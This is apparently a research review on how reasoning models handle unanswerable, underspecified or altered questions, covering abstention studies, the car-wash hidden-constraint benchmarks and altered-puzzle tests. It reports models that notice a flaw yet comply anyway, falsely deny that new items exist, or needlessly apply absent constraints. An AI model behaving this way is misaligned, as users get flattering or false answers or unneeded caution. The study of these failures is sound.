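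This drop reflects both the training and the longer reasoning. Two further tests help to separate their effects. In one, the researchers scored Tülu 3, which has no thinking mode, after each stage of its training. Abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example responses and then from people's preferences between responses, although it got worse on questions with missing details. Abstention then declined when the developers rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check. (In Kou and colleagues' tests of "some", this last stage made no difference to Tülu 3, so the two problems probably don't share a cause.) Training can therefore reduce abstention by itself. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers teaches a model to give one even when it shouldn't.

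In the other test, they kept s1.1's weights fixed and let it think for between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more thinking, its accuracy on answerable questions rose. On unanswerable ones, abstention didn't improve on one set of school math problems and got worse on another. DeepSeek's model showed the same trend, while raising the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 had mixed effects. So extra thinking sometimes reduced abstention in models with this training, but the test didn't include a condition without thinking.

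A system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) describing when a model shouldn't answer definitively partly reversed the loss. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more often, with no significant increase in needless abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the models' underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. Still, if an instruction alone makes a model abstain more appropriately, some of its failures must come from how it decides to respond, not from an inability to recognize the problem.

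### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give "What is the value of *a*?" as a minimal example of a question that lacks information. DeepSeek-R1 thought for several minutes, using thousands of tokens, and then answered 2.

They define a question as having a missing premise if exactly one answer follows from the full set of premises, but removing a premise leaves no answer or several. They created such questions by writing formulas with undefined variables, pairing the start of one word problem with the question from another, and deleting a necessary number or condition. The table shows results for 582 school math problems, both in their original form and with one number deleted.

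| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |

The three reasoning models, in the lower half of the table, wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing as they did on the complete questions, while the other models wrote slightly less. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per response when a number was missing and about 4 times when the question was complete. However, o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table, so a model can reason at length and still decline to answer.

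The paper's fairest comparison is between s1.1-32B and the model it derives from, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After reasoning training, abstention fell from 44.0% to 16.0% on these school problems and from 98.3% to 57.0% on the mismatched ones. A mismatched problem might tell a story about cookies and then ask about pencils. On competition problems, where a missing condition is harder to spot, each model abstained only 15.4% of the time.

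The models often answered these questions despite doubting that they could be solved, so failure to notice the gap doesn't explain the results. Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check each step of the traces for doubts about whether the question was solvable. On the school problems, such doubts appeared in 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, at around the second step on average, and in all of s1.1's. Yet both models abstained on only about one question in six. (The next section covers everyday advice, where models can also notice a problem and comply anyway.) The published figures cover only the faulty questions, so they don't show how often the models raise similar doubts about sound ones. If they do so routinely, an early doubt is weak evidence that a question is faulty. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models gave confident final answers after expressing uncertainty in their traces.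 Counting those doubts as abstention made the models appear to abstain on more of the answerable questions.

A model can also pick up this habit from a small number of another model's responses. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables. The model then wrote longer answers to school problems, especially those with a missing number, and abstained less often. Fan and colleagues attribute the original habit to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers without adequately limiting length, but this experiment shows only that the habit can pass from one model to another.

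### Rewarding a model for stopping

If a model notices a gap in the question early but keeps reasoning, training could reward it for stopping there. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues tried this in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026).

Tsvilodub and colleagues analyzed responses from 83 participants and found no clear difference between the time people spent on answerable and unanswerable questions. Seven reasoning models did worse than the participants at recognizing when to abstain, and their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Models without reasoning training didn't have this weakness overall. The researchers also marked the sentences in the traces that mentioned missing information and found that the models needed at most about a quarter of the trace to identify it.

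Their reward combines the correctness of the response with the proportion of the trace that comes after the model first mentions the gap:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

The trace has *n* sentences, the gap first comes up in sentence *k*, and "correct" is 1 or 0. If a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains after 12 sentences, the reward is about 0.92. If it abstains after 40, the reward is 0.625, and if it guesses an answer after 40, the reward is 0.125.

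This reward improved abstention by an average of 14.7% in four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and shortened their traces by 44%, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. The title overstates the role of efficiency, because two other rewards also improved abstention in all four models. The table shows the length of the models' traces on unanswerable questions.

| Reward | Average trace on unanswerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
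|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 1,261 tokens | – |
| Correctness only | 1,170 tokens | −2 points |
| Correctness, minus a penalty for length | 243 tokens | −9 points |
| Correctness, minus sentences after the gap | 591 tokens | −3 points |

The models rewarded only for correctness learned to abstain while thinking almost as long as before. All three rewards count abstention as the correct response to an unanswerable question, and unanswerable questions made up about 60% of the training data. Most of the improvement probably comes from this direct training to abstain rather than from shorter reasoning. The efficiency term mainly saves computation, and it harms other answers less than a simple length penalty does.

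Reinforcement learning reduced Tülu 3's abstention on AbstentionBench but increased abstention here, so the method itself doesn't make models overconfident. A model learns to answer unanswerable questions when its training never rewards it for declining. Similarly, Saparina and Lapata's model learned to list readings because its training rewarded that. The improvement Tsvilodub and colleagues found may be smaller in ordinary use, because they told all their models in the prompt that information might be missing and tested them on new questions from the same benchmarks used in training.

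### The same weights with thinking off and on

The training results don't show what happens when a user turns thinking on. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, tested 13 models whose thinking can be turned on or off. They asked 300 questions about features of the video game *Minecraft* that its online encyclopedia first documented after March 2025, so that models trained earlier couldn't know the answers. They also checked whether any of the models might have seen the newer pages.

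One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The correct answer is four, but a model without this information should say that it doesn't know. When models had to answer from memory, 8 of the 13 correctly said they didn't know significantly less often with thinking, by 14 percentage points on average, and none did so significantly more often. When the researchers supplied passages from an older version of the encyclopedia, the effect of thinking varied by model.

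Most of the answers that were no longer abstentions instead denied that the thing in question exists. With thinking on and the older passages available, Qwen3-32B replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and so would provide no points, then gave the figure for golden armor in case the user meant that. The passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and the model took copper's absence as proof that copper horse armor didn't exist.

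*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a smaller effect on medical questions. Turning on thinking made Qwen models slightly less likely to abstain when given the option, but also slightly more accurate. Some of the drop in abstention may be appropriate, since a model that can work out more answers has less reason to abstain.

The *Minecraft* result depends more on how researchers score a denial. Thakur and colleagues count it as a failure, because the model has no basis for claiming that the item doesn't exist. When they counted denials as abstentions instead, their finding about thinking changed. The strict rule makes sense when a user asks about something new, because a denial gives them a false statement instead of "I don't know". But if copper horse armor didn't exist, saying so would be the most helpful reply. A model can't tell whether an item is new or nonexistent by thinking longer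 about what it already knows.

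## Does thinking help a model notice what a question takes for granted?

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a now famous test question to a social media post from February 2026. The poster told four chat assistants about a car that needed washing and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

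"Walk" would be a sensible answer if the asker only wanted to get to a place 50 meters away, since walking is quicker and people normally choose between walking and driving by distance. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one model's reply that starting the car and finding a parking spot would take longer than walking. That is true, but the asker's goal was a clean car, so the model had solved the wrong problem.

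In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question through a service run by the company Opper and required each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. According to daily.dev's summary, 11 models chose "drive" in a single run, and only 5 did so in all ten runs. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% chose "drive", so the intended reading is less obvious to people than jokes about the question suggest.

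We can learn little about whether reasoning helps from the reasons the models gave. In Opper's published *1x run results*, each answer comes before its reasoning. If the models wrote them in that order, the reasoning could not have affected the answers. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that reasoning placed after the answer did not help.

### Asking the question both ways

A model that answers "drive" may have inferred that the car has to be there, or it may simply be biased toward driving. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues also ask a version in which the hidden constraint no longer applies. For example, if the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the car isn't needed and walking is the better choice.

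They compare how often a model makes the constraint-respecting choice (here, "drive") in the two versions:

S = p_A − p_R

p_A is the rate when the constraint holds, and p_R is the rate when the researchers have removed it. They call S selectivity. A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so S = 1. On their main benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 made the constraint-respecting choice every time the constraint held, but also 18% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, as does one that always says "walk".

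Most tests of hidden constraints measure only p_A, which gives the model that always says "drive" a perfect score. A fairer accuracy averages the two versions:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (p_A + (1 − p_R))

For the model that always says "drive", this measure is 0.5, the same as guessing. For Opus 4.6 it is 0.91, which is 0.09 below its p_A. p_A overstates a model's performance whenever the model applies absent constraints more often than it misses real ones.

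### The results on CORE-100

The benchmark, CORE-100, consists of 100 everyday scenarios, each with a version where the constraint holds and one where it doesn't. The two versions differ by a very small edit. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. Five people rated each version, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the best action and the edit reversed it. Each model answered each version seven times.

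The last column of the table shows p_A for the 16 scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, as the car does at the car wash.

| Model | Constraint holds (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity (S) | p_A, object must be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
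| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Opus 4.6 ranks first on p_A but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually made the choice that respects the constraint in both versions, and there was no scenario where it usually missed a real constraint. The human figures are somewhat optimistic, because the same ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep.

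Selectivity counts the two errors equally, although they may not be equally serious. Someone who drives 50 meters for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to have the car washed has made a pointless trip. A developer might reasonably accept some unnecessary caution. But the caution still matters for judging whether a model understands a question, because a model that gives the same answer to both versions shows no sign of using the fact that distinguishes them.

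### When something has to be there

Models missed few constraints in most categories. They nearly always noticed that a service didn't offer what the user needed or that a required step hadn't happened. The exception was the car-wash type, where the average p_A was 0.73, compared with 0.92 or more in every other category. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models chose driving only 46% of the time.

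An earlier, broader test by the same researchers found the same weakness. The Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, has 500 prompts, of which 142 are basic scenarios with an active constraint. Fourteen models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average, but only 61.5% when an object had to be present. HOB also varies how tempting the wrong answer is. In its car-wash scenario, the distance is 50 meters, a ten-minute walk or about 2 miles. Across 19 such scenarios, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest temptation to 84.3% with the weakest, although the hidden constraint stayed the same.

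HOB is less useful for measuring selectivity. Its versions without the constraint differ from the originals by about ten words on average, so a change in the answer could come from something else in the wording.

CORE-100 also shows why models miss constraints. In a third version of each scenario, an added clause states the missing fact, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, without giving the answer. This raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97% and gpt-oss-120b's from 87% to 98%. A clause about the color of the couch's cover made almost no difference. These models could use the constraint once the question stated it, so they usually missed it because they didn't retrieve it on their own. Thinking could in principle help if the model writes the missing fact in its trace.

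### Answers with no reasoning at all

Li and colleagues also measured which answer models favor before they write anything. They gave seven open models the car-wash question at 14 distances, from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and a similar question about going for coffee. They started the model's reply with the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

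A positive score favors walking. A score of 4.9, for example, means that the model considers "walk" about 134 times as likely as "drive".

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee | "Drive" first wins, car wash | "Drive" first wins, coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km |
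| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | Never |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m |

Getting a car washed requires driving it there at any distance, but six of the seven models favored walking when the car wash was close. The distance at which they switched to driving ranged from 200 meters to 3 kilometers, depending on the model. Every model favored walking less for the car wash than for the coffee shop, and Li and colleagues conclude that the need to bring the car influences the decision but doesn't determine it. They think even gpt-oss-120b gets the answer right mainly because it has little preference for walking.

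That conclusion fits the six failing models well but is less certain for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers expected a model that understood the constraint to be equally sure of "drive" at every distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. But a long distance is a second reason to drive, so a model that understood the question might still become more confident as the distance grew.

The models also generated no text, so the scores measure only the preference that thinking would have to overturn, not what happens when a model reasons. Starting the reply at "Final:" is probably unfamiliar to a model trained to think before it answers.

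### Asking for step-by-step reasoning

To see whether reasoning could overturn that preference, Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step before answering the CORE-100 questions. Selectivity changed by +0.009 in gpt-oss-120b, +0.004 in DeepSeek-R1, +0.001 in GPT-5.4 and −0.013 in Claude Opus 4.6. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

GPT-5.4's overall p_A rose by less than half a point, and high starting scores can't explain so small a gain. The model missed the constraint in about half of its answers when an object had to be present, so it had plenty of room to improve.

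The test's format may partly explain this result. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that follows this instruction writes any visible reasoning too late to affect its answer. DeepSeek-R1 thinks before its visible reply begins, so a request to think adds little to what it already does. The experiment therefore shows that adding this request to a prompt doesn't help, but it doesn't rule out that reasoning does.

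Two other instructions were to list the conditions for reaching the goal and to break the goal into steps and resources. Breaking the goal down raised DeepSeek-R1's selectivity by 0.041, the only effect among the 12 planned comparisons (three instructions on each of four models) that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

On HOB, telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions had raised the share of the 500 prompts it got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both when the constraint held and when it didn't. But on CORE-100, the same instruction lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.044. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the conflicting results to any one difference between the tests. One possible explanation is that HOB accepts free-form answers, which let a model write its list before it decides.

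A gain in HOB's overall score can also hide a decline on some questions. Listing the conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%, but the whole gain came from questions without the constraint. On questions with the constraint, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Another instruction did harm that p_A alone would not have shown. It told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable and to check whether its answer would still work. DeepSeek-R1's p_A hardly changed, but its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53 because it began respecting constraints that didn't exist.

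### Writing down the goal before answering

A more structured prompt did far better on the car-wash question itself. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six system prompts. Some prompts included STAR, a format for answering job interview questions that covers the situation, task, action and result in that order.

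| System prompt | "Drive" in 20 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role, plus details about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role, plus STAR | 17 |
| Role, plus STAR and the details | 19 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 |

The details included where the car was parked, in the driveway, so the model could easily have worked out that it had to be moved. It still recommended walking in most of those trials. STAR added no facts but worked much better, and Jo attributes this to the line where the model states the task. That line was mainly about the car in all 17 correct trials, for example getting the car to the car wash, and about the person in the three wrong ones.

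This is some of the most direct evidence that a written step can determine how a model reads a question. But there were only three failures, so the pattern could be a coincidence. The model may also have written down whichever task fit an answer it was already likely to give.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tried STAR on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a prompt of about ten lines, the model answered "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a follow-up. When Jo put the same STAR instructions inside an interview-coaching app's prompt of more than 60 lines, the model answered "drive" in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

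Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal test, the model began its reply with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the STAR steps, pointed out that the car had to be there and recommended driving.

That reply can't be typical of the failures, because most replies never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after answering. Jo found this point in none of the 20 trials with the first profile and 7 of the 20 with the second. The long prompt also differed in casting the model as a candidate in a job interview and setting a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers. Jo didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score may be partly due to the newer model.

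Both studies measure only p_A, and on a single question. A score of 100 out of 100 means that p_A is 1, but selectivity could still be anything from 0 to 1. If the task line works as Jo thinks, then when a user wants a gift card, the model should write a task about the card and advise walking. If STAR only makes the model more cautious, the model will recommend driving for the gift card too.

Li and colleagues' instruction to break down the goal is similar to STAR, and they did score it on both versions. Besides the small gain in DeepSeek-R1, it changed selectivity by +0.010 in Opus 4.6, −0.014 in GPT-5.4 and −0.056 in gpt-oss-120b. These results make a large general benefit from STAR less likely, although the requirement to answer on the first line may have limited the effect of these prompts too.

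### Thinking off and on

Neither CORE-100 nor the STAR studies compare the same model with thinking on and off. Li and colleagues ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting and say that they didn't test reasoning budgets with paired scoring. A high score in the CORE-100 table therefore doesn't show that thinking helped. Setting a temperature disabled thinking in Jo's 100-trial follow-up, so the perfect score there came from reasoning in the visible reply.

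Thinking doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a hidden constraint. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks, yet when the hidden constraint was that an object had to be present, it was right only 57.8% of the time on HOB and 85% on CORE-100.

Comparing the open models' answers without any text to their ordinary ones doesn't measure the effect of thinking, because the questions and formats differ too much. The results also point in opposite directions for two of the models. Without text, Qwen3-32B favored "walk" on all 18 versions of the car-wash question and two similar ones, about a gas station and a tire shop, but it got 54.4% of HOB's object-must-be-present questions right when it could write a reply. gpt-oss-120b favored "drive" on 16 of the 18 without text, but got only 31.7% right on HOB when it could write a reply.

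*BrainBench* comes closer because it covers extended thinking separately. Its 100 brainteasers include one about walking or driving a rental car to the return lot. Thinking hurt on some questions about physical intuition, but the best model overall was still Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, at 80.3%. However, the questions have no second version with the constraint removed, so a model can do well by being cautious. A better test would run CORE-100 on a model such as Qwen3-32B with thinking off and on, and compare each of p_A and p_R across the two settings. If both rose by the same amount, thinking would have made the model more cautious without making it any better at noticing the constraint.

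### Requests that can't work

The car-wash question has a good answer, but Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, also study requests that take an impossible condition for granted. In one, a landscaper wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand by hand in a funnel with both ends open. The request gives the distance, load limit, walking speed and price per trip, then asks for the number of trips and the total cost. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to raise their score on an exam that is already over.

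Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 such items, with an average of six distracting numbers each. As with the ill-posed math questions in the previous section, the right response is to point out the problem. A judge model labels each response according to when the model notices the problem and what it does next:

- **Strict Pass:** it notices at once and declines the task.
- **Sycophantic Compliance:** it notices early but completes the task anyway.
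- **CoT Hijacked:** it gets absorbed in the numbers and notices only later. (CoT stands for chain of thought.)
- **Hard Fail:** it never objects.

Another label covers refusals that show no understanding. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of items, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models avoided the trap less often, and recognized it late more often, on items with more distracting numbers.

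The "CoT Hijacked" label records only the order of events, though its name suggests that thinking did harm. The judge reads the whole response, including any exposed chain of thought, and looks for recognition within the first 30%. A model that starts calculating in its trace, catches the mistake and then correctly warns the user could therefore get this label, which counts as a failure. Catching early mistakes is one of the main uses of a trace. This scoring may also put models with visible traces at a disadvantage against those whose traces are hidden from the judge.

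### Noticing and going ahead anyway

Many models pointed out the problem and then completed the task. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after recognizing a trap, but they exclude responses in which the model recognized the trap and declined. The last column below, calculated from their published rates, includes those responses and shows how often a model complied after noticing the problem early.

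| Model | Avoided the trap | Noticed early but complied | Complied, as a share of early recognitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 13.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 34% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 62% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 42.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 70% |

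Several models still notice the problem in a question much more often than they act on it. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem early about as often as Opus 4.7 did (71% of items against 68%), so most of the difference in their avoidance scores comes from what they did next. Failures like GLM-5.1's are hard to call misreadings, and more thinking may not fix them, since the model has already found the fact it needed.

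Wu and colleagues then returned to the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied. When asked only whether the underlying claim was possible, without the surrounding task, the same models gave a proper objection in 90.1–96.5% of cases. A gentle hint before the original task worked about as well for three of the models (89.6–98.8%), but it worked only 60.1% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6.

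They conclude from this that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. That is plausible for these cases but not very surprising, since each model had already mentioned the problem in its first response. The follow-up left out the more important cases, in which the model never objected and may have lacked the knowledge.

### Why one model can lead one test and fail the other

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of SaliTrap's traps, which puts it tenth of 12. This is partly because Wu and colleagues chose SaliTrap's questions to make models fail. They tried candidate questions on four models, kept those that led to failures, and rewrote natural-sounding ones whose trap the models spotted too easily. They say that SaliTrap isn't meant to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

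The way the items were selected explains the low scores in general better than it explains DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rank. The pool of models used to select them included the two top models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If anything, choosing items that fooled those two should have helped the other models by comparison.

The two tests also require different behavior. In CORE-100, a model only has to pick which of two actions works. In SaliTrap, the user asks for a calculation, and the model has to object without being prompted and refuse to do it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed the problem early in almost half of its responses but usually went on to complete the task. CORE-100 doesn't test whether a model goes ahead after noticing a problem.

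A short instruction to check whether the task is physically possible raised avoidance from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Requiring the models to begin their answers by stating whether the task was feasible raised avoidance less, to 43.8% and 32.1%. Under that requirement, GLM-5.1 failed outright on only 0.2% of items, so on most of the items not counted as avoidance, it had presumably noticed the problem and carried on.

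Every SaliTrap item is impossible, however, so a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score. To show that these instructions improve a model's judgment, the researchers would also need to test possible versions of the same tasks, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, and count how often the model wrongly refuses to help.

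## When does thinking replace the question asked with a familiar one?

In a classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle. Each picks a direction at random and walks along the edges. What is the probability that two of them meet head-on? Each ant has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns. The ants avoid meeting only if they all go clockwise or all counterclockwise, so the answer is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4.

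*PHANTOM RECALL* includes a version of the classic ant puzzle in which all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". They walk the same way, so the probability that they meet is 0. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", and then solved the classic puzzle correctly.

It's debatable whether this is a misreading. Nobody can pick one given direction at random, so the phrase looks like a slip, and a person might correct it the same way. Another of the paper's puzzles is a clearer case. In the original, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of armed men and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they must be dead. The altered version says three days. One model had the right number but kept the familiar answer, falsely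 claiming that the lions would be dead or extremely weak by then.

### The same models on altered problems

These examples don't show whether thinking causes the substitution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* with ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems. Eighty of them are puzzles based on ten classic ones, changed so that the answer is trivial. For example, one asks how to measure 3 gallons when one of the jugs holds exactly 3 gallons.

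Another example is based on Fibonacci's rabbits. In the classic version, a newborn pair matures and then produces another pair every month, giving 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 pairs in successive months. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of pairs never changes. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected that answer in its trace as trivial, treated the rabbits as only "temporarily infertile", and went back to the classic sequence.

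The other 84 items are competition math problems with an added condition. GPT-4o-mini proposed five changes to each of 220 problems from the collections AIME and MATH500. Another model, o4-mini, then checked that each new problem was valid, solvable and different from the original, and a person with mathematical training reviewed the problems. Of the 1,100 candidates, 84 were kept.

The table shows accuracy for the four models that Jang and colleagues ran with thinking off and on.

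| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |

Thinking lowered accuracy for every model on every task. The drop was large on all tasks for both Qwen3 models but only on the puzzles for Claude, and Gemini's drops were small enough to be due to chance. The models were told to reason step by step in both modes, so the comparison is between a short visible explanation and a long thinking trace.

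The math results are less trustworthy than the puzzle results, because the answer key is wrong for three of the six sample math items printed in the paper. The task in one is to find all *x* such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key lists 3 and −1, although −1 makes the denominator zero. In another, the key lists 1/36 as the smallest possible value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. In the third, it lists a smallest value where none exists. A model that solved these items correctly would be marked wrong, and careful thinking makes a correct solution more likely. The puzzles need no such calculation, and they also show the largest drops.

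### Noticing the changed condition and dropping it

Jang and colleagues wanted to separate models that never took in the changed condition from models that took it in and then ignored it. They therefore also calculated accuracy using only the responses that reflected the condition:

p-pass@1 = correct responses that reflect the condition ÷ all responses that reflect the condition

This is close to the second factor in the first section's formula, the chance of solving a question given the intended reading. With thinking, 96.3% of Qwen3-32B's responses to the puzzles reflected the condition, up from 84.2%, but accuracy among those responses fell from 74.3% to 38.3%. If the measure is right, thinking made the model more likely to detect the change but much less likely to apply it when solving the puzzle.

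The measure probably exaggerates the second effect. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a response reflected the condition by comparing its first 15 paragraphs with the correct solution. A short response may fit entirely within that limit, so the judge was more likely to see the final answer when thinking was off. The choice of measure can also reverse a result. On altered AIME problems, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, got more answers right than its base model (52.2% against 45.8%) but scored lower on p-pass@1 (56.6% against 59.1%). But for Qwen3-32B on the puzzles, plain accuracy fell by 30 points too.

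The researchers describe three patterns in the traces. In "interpretation overload", the model considers several readings of a plain statement and switches between them. In "input distrust", it treats the unusual condition as a typo or a translation error. For example, one puzzle included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs), and a model treated that statement as a typo. In "partial instruction attention", the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

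They also measured how much of a trace follows the original problem. They converted the wording of each paragraph to numbers and checked whether it was closer to a solution to the original problem or to the altered one. A trace of 20 paragraphs in which 12 are closer to the original solution has a contamination ratio of 60%. Accuracy barely changed until this ratio reached about 40%, then fell steeply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, contamination also grew as the trace went on. The measure doesn't distinguish between recalling the classic puzzle to reject it and solving it, which may be why moderate contamination barely affected accuracy.

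### Less thinking, or a hint

Jang and colleagues tried limiting Qwen3-32B's thinking. Separately, they added hints that the problem contained no typos and that the model should follow the instructions as given. The table shows accuracy on the altered and original problems.

| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
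| High budget | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Medium budget | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| Low budget (2,000 tokens) | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| No limit, best of three hints | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

Less thinking raised accuracy on altered problems but lowered it on the originals, so a fixed limit on thinking is useful only to someone who knows which kind of problem is coming. The best hint brought accuracy on altered AIME problems almost back to its level without thinking (43.4%) and did not lower accuracy on the originals. On altered MATH500 problems, it recovered more than half of the loss. Much of the harm from thinking in this model may therefore come from treating the question as unreliable, which a one-sentence hint can reduce. The researchers' summary understates how well the hint worked, because it stresses that the model kept falling back on familiar reasoning.

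By contrast, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its accuracy from 26.5% to 38.5% on altered MATH500 problems and from 19.1% to 22.8% on altered AIME problems. The scores the paper uses to compare o4-mini with other models are identical to its low-effort scores, so the comparison understates its accuracy at high effort.

### Why reasoning models can still do better

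*PHANTOM RECALL* seems to contradict these results. Its researchers wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles and tested 11 models, which were nearly perfect on the originals. On the variants, the models the paper calls "thinking" beat those it calls "non-thinking".

| "Thinking" model | "Non-thinking" model | Only the first was right | Only the second was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3: 59.7% | GPT-4o: 29.5% | 48 variants | 3 variants |
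| Gemini 2.5 Pro: 58.4% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 48.3% | 33 variants | 18 variants |
| Claude Sonnet 4: 54.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 46.3% | 37 variants | 25 variants |

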